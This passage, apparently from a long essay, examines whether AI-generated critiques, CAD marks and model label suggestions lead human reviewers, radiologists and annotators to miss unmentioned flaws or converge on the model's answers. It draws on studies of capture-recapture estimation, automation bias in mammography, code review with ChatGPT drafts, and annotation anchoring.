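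Naming some flaws also doesn't necessarily make raters find fewer of the others. In the 1990s, Porter, Votta and Basili gave software reviewers specific procedures for finding particular classes of defect. According to a summary on a University of Maryland page, the experiments used 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers in teams of three. Reviewers found more of the defects their own procedure covered and no fewer of the others. Reviewers with an ordinary checklist did no better than those with no method. The procedures told reviewers how to look for defects but didn't supply any findings, so the result may not carry over to critiques. Still, it is a fair reason to doubt that directing people's attention to some flaws must make them miss others.

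### Estimating what everyone missed

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many flaws a report contains. Capture-recapture estimates the number from the overlap between two people's lists of flaws. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If the share is small, the lake must hold many more fish than they marked.

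*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives the mathematician George Pólya's version of the argument for misprints. Say that one proofreader finds a share *p* of the *N* errors in a text, a second finds a share *q*, and they work independently. The first list then has about *pN* errors, the second about *qN*, and both lists share about *pqN*. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of shared errors cancels *p* and *q*, leaving *N*:

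estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each person found and *m* is the number that both found. The readers don't need to know how good they are. In the example, two unaided raters find 8 flaws each and share 3.2 on average, so the estimate is 64 / 3.2, or 20, which is correct.

Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Inspectors read a design separately before they met. The overlap between their lists of faults gave an estimate of how many were left, which the team could use to decide whether to inspect the design again. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 review sessions, but they didn't know the true number of faults in any of them, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a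 Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026). They asked the inspectors whether the estimates were plausible.

If both raters see the critique that names 10 flaws, each finds 10.5, and 8.3 of these are the same because both raters accept most of what the critique says. The estimated total drops to 13.2. Together they have found 12.7 different flaws, so they would conclude that less than one is left in the report, when in fact 7.3 are. Two unaided raters would have found practically the same number, 12.8, but would have correctly estimated that about 7 remained.

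The formula treats overlap as a sign that the raters have seen nearly everything. Here the overlap comes from the list that both of them were given. More generally, if the two raters have the same chance of finding any particular flaw, but that chance varies from flaw to flaw, the estimate comes out at about

*N* / (1 + *v*²),

where *v* is the standard deviation of the chance across flaws divided by its average. With equal chances, *v* is zero and the estimate is right. The critique pushes half the chances up to 0.9 and the other half down to 0.15, which makes *v* about 0.71 and the estimate 20 / 1.51.

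Capture-recapture tended to underestimate the number of remaining flaws long before language models, because some flaws are always easier to spot than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that the method gives low estimates because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. In an example from *Hazards of optimal proofreading*, proofreaders catch an error 90 percent of the time on average, but some errors are harder to catch than others. An estimate that ignored this variation was too low by a factor of 22.

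*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper favored a version that allows some defects to be easier to find than others. It also noted that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, which violates the method's assumption that they work independently. Raters who read the same critique also violate this assumption, even if they never speak to each other.

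Invented flaws also distort the estimate. If only one rater reports an invented flaw, it lengthens that rater's list without adding to the overlap, so the estimate goes up. Takamatsu and colleagues compare this to a problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. But when an invented flaw comes from a shared critique, both raters may accept it, and then it looks confirmed.

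People still apply the method to work done with AI. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, cites it to support the view that two or three structured review passes catch nearly all defects. That is reasonable if each pass misses different things, but when every pass starts from the same critique, close agreement is weak evidence that the work is free of defects.

One repair is to apply the formula separately to named and unnamed flaws. In the example, this gives 9 × 9 / 8.1 = 10 named flaws and 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.225 = 10 unnamed ones, which add up to the correct total of 20. Briand and colleagues describe earlier work that similarly improved estimates by sorting defects into groups with more equal chances of detection. However, two aided raters would have no unnamed flaws in common in about 80 percent of cases, and the estimate is undefined when the overlap is zero, as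 Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* points out. Solving this problem would take more raters, or a few who hadn't seen the critique.

### What a decisive experiment must contain

To test whether a critique narrows what raters notice, an experimenter needs to know which flaws are present, have some raters look for them without the critique, and report results separately for flaws the critique mentions and flaws it omits.

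Planting flaws lets researchers know what there is to find, but planted flaws can be unrealistic. Briand and colleagues cite an old objection that defects put into software on purpose are much easier to find than natural ones. AI models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he had to start deleting text from the papers to make the errors harder to find. Errors written by a model can also read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, human raters checked 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and judged that 34 percent didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them. It may be better to plant real errors, as was done for the NASA inspections. People had made those defects and later caught them, and the experimenters put them back into the documents before the inspection.

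Unaided raters show how hard each flaw is to find, but an even cleaner design would choose at random which flaws a critique names. The experimenter could write a comment on each of the 20 flaws, then put ten of the comments, chosen at random, in one critique and the rest in another. Each flaw would then be named for some raters and not for others. Real critics don't omit flaws at random, so the experiment should also include a group that sees a model's own critique.

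An overall detection rate is ambiguous without separate results for named and unnamed flaws, as it was in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Tufano and colleagues planted flaws and included an unaided group, but their main comparison combined all the planted flaws, whether or not ChatGPT had mentioned them. Developers found a median of 50 percent of the planted flaws with or without ChatGPT's review.

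Each document also needs several raters in every group, because pooled coverage and overlap can't be calculated from a single list. To distinguish an unnamed-flaw detection rate of 0.4 from the break-even rate of 0.245, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about 140 chances to find a flaw. Fourteen raters, each looking for ten unnamed flaws, would provide that many, though the true requirement is somewhat higher because a careless rater tends to miss several flaws at once.

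## When a machine points out some flaws, do people overlook the others?

They can, and the clearest evidence comes from people who search images. Hospitals have long used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to check. Much like one point in a critique, a mark draws attention to a possible problem in one place and gives no information about the rest. Images also suit the question better than essays because an eye tracker can record which parts a person looked at.

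### Marks on three-quarters of the targets

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) ran the cleanest test, in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* People with no medical training looked for targets hidden in noisy images. Some had a simulated CAD system that marked 75 percent of the targets and a few things that weren't targets. Others had no marks.

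People shown the marks found 97 percent of the marked targets but only 56 percent of the unmarked ones. People who saw no marks found 81 percent of the targets. The unmarked targets were no harder to find than the rest, so the marks lowered the detection rate for them by 25 percentage points.

The marks still helped overall in this experiment. People found 97 percent of the marked targets, which made up three-quarters of the total, and 56 percent of the unmarked ones. That comes to about 87 percent of all targets, six points better than without marks. Drew told AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the benefit on marked targets was roughly balanced by the loss on unmarked ones. Detection fell 25 points on unmarked targets and rose 16 points on marked ones, but three times as many targets were marked, so the total gain was larger than the total loss.

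If both detection rates stayed the same, a system that marked fewer than about 61 percent of the targets would leave people worse off than no marks. Adding a second observer also changes the result, because two unaided people who miss targets independently would both miss 3.6 percent of them, while two people with marks would both miss 4.9 percent. These figures are projections from the averages, but they show that detection rates from a real experiment can produce the pattern in the invented example, where each rater does better but the group does worse.

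People who saw the marks took about as long as people who didn't, but they spent much more of that time on the marked areas and less searching everywhere else.

### Noticing a flaw and judging it

In a second experiment, Drew and colleagues made the targets easy to see but hard to identify, so the marks were a guide to what an object was rather than where to look. The marks had no measurable benefit. People with marks again examined less of the image, but they did not do significantly worse on the unmarked targets. Only 47 people took part in the two experiments together, so a modest drop in performance on those targets could have gone undetected.

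The difference makes sense because when an object is plainly visible, people know there is something to decide about, whether or not the software has marked it. They can't make a decision about a faint target unless they look in the right place.

Written work contains both kinds of problem. A lawyer reading a contract will come to the liability clause and have to judge whether its wording is acceptable. The missing winter figures in the bus report are more like the faint target, since nothing in the report prompts the rater to think about batteries in the cold. If the laboratory result carries over to text, critiques should do the most harm with flaws like the missing figures, which a rater finds only by asking a question of her own.

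Judging has a different weakness, in that people do worse when the software gives a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. They saw a suggested category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to hospitals.

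*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a milder case, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgments at a rate of 7 percent. Both experiments measured over-reliance on wrong advice, whereas the main risk of a critique that omits a flaw is that the rater will search less well.

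### Where radiologists look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), twelve radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read them with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

When they used the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast. The area near the points where their eyes paused fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent of the total. They looked at the actual cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their overall reading time hardly changed. As in the laboratory, their attention moved toward the places the software marked.

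The readers' accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on the usual measure, which is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Gommers and colleagues reasonably describe the narrower gaze as a more efficient search, since radiologists lose nothing by spending less time on healthy tissue. But these averages cover all 75 cancers, and they could rise even if readers overlooked more of the few that the AI didn't mark, as happened with the untrained observers.

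In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that radiologists felt reassured by a low AI score and moved on quickly, and took a second look when the score was high. Although she acknowledged that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers, she thought the risk was relatively low because several studies had found AI to be as good as radiologists at reading mammograms. That argument supports using the AI, but it doesn't show that people still catch its mistakes.

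Marks can also speed up a search. Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, showed 42 readers videos of the inside of the colon, each with one polyp. When software marked the polyp, readers' eyes typically reached it in 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58, and correct identifications rose from 74 to 87 percent. The marks also held inexperienced readers' attention for longer. Because no video had a second polyp, the experiment could not test whether marking one polyp makes readers miss another.

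### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied cancers that an AI left unmarked. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked.

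The typical reader recognized about ten of the 14 missed cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. Median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71 percent to 39 percent.

The readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That may be part of it, but a 6 percent drop in pauses seems too small to account for losing almost half the detections. Some readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

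With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy women whose images had false marks, up from 21 percent without it. So in both groups of images, readers became less likely to call a woman back for more tests. If they had grown more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, that alone would have lowered both their sensitivity and their false alarms. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

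Low scores may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's images. The AI placed three marks on them, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious without the AI, but two did so with it. A reader could take a score of 10 to mean the spot probably wasn't cancer. A critique that calls a problem "minor" could have a similar effect on a rater who would otherwise have taken it seriously.

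The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, far more than a good system should miss in practice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI working alone caught 83.6 percent of cancers. If an AI misses about 16 percent of cancers and readers' sensitivity drops 32 points on those, they lose about 5 points of sensitivity overall. To break even, they would have to gain a little more than 6 points on the other cancers. The AI's marks could well help them that much, so readers could do worse on unmarked cancers and still do better on average.

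### A trial with 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that tested whether AI helps in real screening. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

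| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most here because a cancer that radiologists overlook when the AI doesn't mark it may later cause symptoms and be found between screenings. The AI group had fewer cancers found between screenings, but the difference was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

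This is good evidence against a large overall loss. It is stronger because the AI also determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, as Lund University explains. A woman whose cancer got a low score could therefore have lost both the mark and the second radiologist, yet the number of cancers found between screenings did not rise significantly. But because the trial compared whole screening procedures, it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting, and gains elsewhere could have hidden losses on unmarked cancers.

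The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including those that appeared later, that screening caught. The percentages imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more, yet only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced in that time. Catching them early may still save lives, but an increase in findings is a poor guide to how many things people still miss.

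### Developers who start from a draft

Tufano's experiment with professional developers is the closest match to written critiques. The previous section compared two of its groups of reviews, but there was also a third. In all, 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and a third from a complete draft that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote that draft themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

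| | No draft | ChatGPT's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's drafts already identified 42 percent of the planted issues on average. A developer who kept all of those and found half of the rest, as she might without help, would end up with 71 percent. The median for developers with the drafts was 50 percent, no better than for those working alone. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the drafts biased the developers, who added hardly any planted issues to the ones ChatGPT had identified.

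One serious issue that ChatGPT missed was in a program that converted numbers to base 8 instead of hexadecimal (base 16). Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the others that developers had found on their own averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. A developer who started from ChatGPT's draft could therefore submit a longer review made up largely of less important points.

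The narrowing also appears in individual programs. For the Java version of the same number converter, Tufano and colleagues compare three reviews written from scratch with three based on ChatGPT's draft. The unaided reviews contained eight issues on lines that neither of the other two reviewers had commented on, compared with three in the reviews based on the draft.

I doubt that the experiment settles the matter, however.

 

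In the statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's draft on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but with only 24 reviews in each group, the draft could have helped or hurt considerably. The margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to double, so a developer who would find 50 percent of the issues unaided might find anywhere from 33 to 66 percent with the draft.

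The comparison between 42 and 50 percent is also between an average and a median. Suppose developers kept 81 percent of the planted issues that the draft named, the rate at which they kept its issues overall. If they found 50 percent of all planted issues on average, they found about 28 percent of the unnamed ones. If the average was 60 percent, they found about 45 percent of the unnamed ones, close to what unaided developers found across all the issues. The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would make even the 28 percent figure less alarming.

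Developers with ChatGPT's draft also kept looking for problems. They added 4.7 issues of their own per review, and 181 of the 371 lines they commented on received no comments from either of the other groups. Unaided developers reported more issues, 7.7 per review, but ChatGPT would surely have named some of those.

The complete draft offers a better check, because it contained only the planted issues, an average of four per program. Unaided developers found about half of these, so roughly 5.7 of the 7.7 issues they reported must have been other problems. Developers with the complete draft added 5.6 issues, none of them planted. By this rough count, they reported as many other problems as the unaided developers, although over fewer lines, so a list of four accurate points evidently didn't stop them from looking further.

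That is encouraging for stronger critics. When asked in one sentence for a detailed review, GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues, and a model from late 2026 would presumably miss far fewer. If a critic names every serious flaw, it matters much less whether the rater finds anything else. But the complete draft named every planted issue, so the experiment can't show how well developers would have found one that it missed. The draft also contained no false points, so the experiment can't show whether developers checked each point or just accepted the list. And the draft was less than half as long as ChatGPT's typical draft, which may have left developers more energy for their own search.

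Comments can widen a search. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some with another reviewer's comments already visible. The comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A critique that mentions one unchecked input might similarly lead a rater to look for others. This probably depends largely on whether she treats the point as an example of what to look for or as part of a complete list of flaws.

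### Why people miss what the machine leaves out

Redirected search fits the eye-tracking results best. People have limited time and attention, and marks draw both toward particular places. If this is the main cause, people should look at less of the material in about the same total time. Drew and colleagues found this pattern, as did Gommers and Verboom with radiologists. The developers' comments also clustered around the lines in their drafts.

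Whether people overlook other flaws may depend on when the machine's marks appear. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, points out that marks shown from the start can change a radiologist's search strategy, whereas marks shown later allow the usual systematic search. A critique at the top of a rating form is like the early marks, because raters can see it from the start.

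People may also stop looking too early. *The message matters* (2024), a study of simple "cancer" or "no cancer" messages, notes that people who search for something rare often stop before they have looked everywhere. Serious flaws are also rare in good AI answers. A critique could make the problem worse, either because a rater feels finished after confirming a few flaws or because she takes an empty critique to mean that nothing is wrong. ChatGPT's draft for one of the stopwatch programs reported no issues, although the program contained four planted ones.

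On average, people with help took at least as long as people without it, so the times don't support early stopping as a general explanation. But an average can hide faster reading of material that the AI doesn't flag and slower reading of material that it does. Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI placed no marks and 34 seconds when it placed four or more. Images with many marks may be harder to read anyway, so the marks may not account for the whole difference.

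People may also trust the tool to be complete. If so, telling them about its weaknesses should make them search more thoroughly. *The message matters* cites earlier work in which people were more likely to search exhaustively when told that a CAD system was less accurate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also notes that what people are told about CAD affects how much they over-rely on it.

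The source of the first opinion may matter too. In the double-reading study, radiologists giving a second reading caught 85.2 percent of cancers when an AI had read first and 90.7 percent when another radiologist had, even though the AI and the first radiologists had caught almost the same share on their own. Trust is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and second readers who had to dismiss those may have dismissed some true ones as well.

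The evidence for trust among the developers is weak. They rated their confidence in their reviews at 3.5 out of 5 without a draft, 3.7 with ChatGPT's draft and 3.8 with the complete one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But people can rely on a list without feeling more confident, particularly if they never consider what it might leave out.

Checking the machine's points also takes time. Developers given the complete draft spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote reviews from scratch, even though every point in the draft was correct. They had no fixed time limit, so they could spend the extra time, and their sessions were longer on average. A rater limited to twenty minutes per answer would have to take those five minutes from her own reading. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure didn't make wrong advice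 overturn correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

This last cause would affect even a rater who knows that the critique is incomplete. A warning wouldn't give her back the time she spends on the critique, and a longer critique would take more of it. Order could matter too. In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. A rater who starts with the critique's points may have less attention left for the rest of the work.

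## What happens to labels when annotators see a model's suggestion first?

Annotators usually accept the model's suggestion. They are raters who sort material into categories, for instance by marking the themes in an interview, and researchers often treat their labels as the correct answers when testing a model. When several annotators see the same suggestion, their labels become more like each other's and more like the model's.

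### The same quotes with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how seeing a model's suggestions first changes the labels annotators choose. The 410 online workers in the study made more than 7,000 annotations. Most labeled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, using a codebook (a list of labels with definitions) with 20 labels grouped under seven themes. Others labeled 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, using 41 labels under nine themes. Five people labeled each quote in each version of the experiment, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

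One group saw no suggestions. Three groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, one as text, one as text with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlighted answers. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model.

Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions, though the researchers had expected them to save time. Annotators of the New York quotes spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted answers, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's text suggestions and 91 with Llama's suggestions. For the Boston quotes, the average rose from 72 seconds to 84. Part of the increase may be because everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were.

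Annotators who saw the model's suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did no better or worse on test questions, which people failed about 12 percent of the time. But the researchers had chosen test quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so the questions couldn't measure how people handled ambiguous quotes.

The effect on the labels was large. This table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators of the New York quotes also chose:

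| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the answers were already highlighted. A note that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful people found them.

Majority voting probably made the shift larger. Suppose five annotators decide independently, and each has a 45 percent chance of choosing a particular label. A majority will choose it about 41 percent of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70 percent, a majority will choose it about 84 percent of the time, so a 25-point shift for each annotator becomes a 43-point shift in the majority label.

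These percentages cover only the labels that GPT-4 suggested, so they don't show whether annotators became worse at noticing themes it left out, as radiologists did with unmarked cancers. Schroeder and colleagues released their annotations, so someone could check this.

### How a model comes to set its own test

In one New York quote, the speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and adds, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." The suggested label was "Employers", which the codebook defines as a workplace that influenced someone's health decisions. But Phipps could also be a civic organization, and the codebook separately lists employment among the resources that helped people during the pandemic. The speaker sounds grateful, which might count as hope or as trust in a community organization. An annotator could also reasonably choose no label, because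 the speaker doesn't mention a health decision.

With invented votes, the quote shows how a model's suggestion can improve its own test score:

1. The model suggests "Employers".
2. Without seeing this, two annotators choose "Civic organizations", two choose the label for helpful resources and one chooses "Employers". No label gets three votes, so the model's answer counts as wrong.
3. Five other annotators see the suggestion. It is plausible, and four of them accept it.
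4. "Employers" now has a majority and becomes the correct answer.
5. The researchers compare the model's labels with the correct answers, and the same suggestion counts as right.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of this effect with the F1 score, a common way to grade a model's labels. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct labels that the model gave:

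F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Researchers graded GPT-4 twice, first against the majority labels of unaided annotators and then against the majority labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times.

| Label | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
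| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A researcher who saw only the second column would conclude that either model was nearly ready to replace the annotators.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied it for second. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two counts.

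A project that has people review a model's labels to save money can easily end up grading the model against its own suggestions without meaning to. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators check a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts. They agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the model's labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50 percent longer, so the annotators went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts. The small drop suggests that the suggestions had less influence here than in New York, though two annotators are too few to be sure.

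The problem is older than language models. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three answer keys for the grammatical structure of the same 360 sentences. For the first, one person annotated the sentences from scratch and a second person reviewed the result. For the other two, people corrected the output of two different parsers, which are programs that work out grammatical structure. Both parsers scored about 82 percent against the key written from scratch, but 89 and 88 percent against the corrected versions of their own output.

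Each parser also scored 84 or 85 percent against the corrected output of the other. Using a different model to draft the labels therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models can share tendencies that people don't have. GPT-4 and Llama probably do too, since their labels for the New York quotes matched each other's (with an average F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched the unaided annotators'.

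### When the suggestion is plainly right or wrong

Unlike the Phipps quote, which may have no single right label, a company's reported emissions have a right value. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed to AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves and deliberately included some errors like those language models had made in earlier work.

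Workers caught 82 percent of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. But they caught only 31 percent of figures that broke the rules on what to count, even though the rules were on every screen. A worker can catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. A figure that breaks a rule may be exactly where she expects it, so she has to remember to check it against the rules as well.

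No group worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether trust in AI caused the low figure. Workers who didn't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes alone. Workers also didn't accept every suggestion. For a table from BlackBerry, the suggested figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21 percent of workers judged it correctly.

Beck and colleagues found that workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic traits did. About 1,200 of the workers had filled in a questionnaire on AI and automation about a week before the task. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to like AI, which could make them poor judges of their own systems' labels.

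Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10 percent, but this half did no better than the other. This is a weak test of incentives, since the average worker could expect to earn only about 7.5 pence from the bonus. Extra effort also can't help someone who doesn't understand a rule.

When workers had to type in the right value for every figure they rejected, they accepted more wrong figures, presumably to avoid the extra work, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for workers who could reject a figure without replacing it.

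### Experts who start from a model's list

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may be unusually easy to influence. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an early study, suggests that experts are susceptible too. Four policy experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics. Two of them also got a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had generated.

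| | Without the model's list | With the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Topics listed by each expert | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics that both experts listed | 8 | 6 |
| Different topics before discussion | 27 | 20 |
| Topics after the pair agreed on a list | 27 | 12 |

The experts with GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and added few of their own. But their two lists were no more alike than the unaided pair's, with about 30 percent of each pair's distinct topics appearing on both lists. The aided pair had fewer topics in total and cut more when they compared lists.

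All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five had no equivalent on GPT-4's list and were included because the unaided pair had considered them important. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it took up only about 6 percent of the first transcripts. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have discussed that topic.

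With only four people, the numbers could easily have come out differently. Each expert also worked on an assigned transcript, and some interviews may simply have covered more topics than others. A longer list isn't always better either, since the four together ended up with fewer topics than the unaided pair had proposed.

In a second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four experts, though for one by only about 0.03. Unlike the online workers, the experts were also much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96.

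### Removed error or lost variety?

More agreement with a model can be an improvement, because unaided people make many mistakes. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts answered detailed questions about 100 papers on datasets, and a second expert checked the answers. The researchers then found that 26 percent of the annotations they re-examined were still wrong. They concluded that annotators "frequently overlook fine-grained details" and that help from a model could reduce such errors. But they used a model's output when re-examining the annotations, so its suggestions may have influenced the 26 percent figure too.

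*WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives a clearer case of a model catching something annotators missed. Annotators labeled personal attributes of speakers in more than 10,000 examples and saw a model's labels only after making their own judgments. In one example, the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", they had missed the label "vegetarian". This was probably an oversight rather than a valuable difference of opinion.

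Seeing the suggestion first can therefore raise agreement either by reducing annotators' errors or by keeping them from considering other defensible readings. The agreement score goes up by the same amount in both cases.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labeled them, for instance as normal or abnormal. With a model's suggestions, they worked 23 percent faster and their agreement with each other rose from 0.62 to 0.67. They seem to have converged mostly on timing. The spread in the end times they marked fell by about 40 percent, while the variety of their labels hardly changed.

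They measured variety by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of the video's time segments that received each label. Entropy is zero if everyone uses one label throughout, and it rises as the labels become more varied and evenly spread. It fell only from 1.18 to 1.17. People disagreeing by a second or two about the end of a fight is probably noise, so losing that disagreement does no harm.

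However, entropy can stay the same even when a reading disappears. For example, it doesn't change if annotators used to divide evenly between "argument" and "fight" and now divide evenly between "fight" and "robbery". The volunteers relabeled half of the model's suggested events but never deleted any, so the model may still have shaped which events they considered. Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that their study was too small to rule out a subtle loss of minority readings.

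A more direct approach is to ask people whether they stand by their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and briefly explained each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

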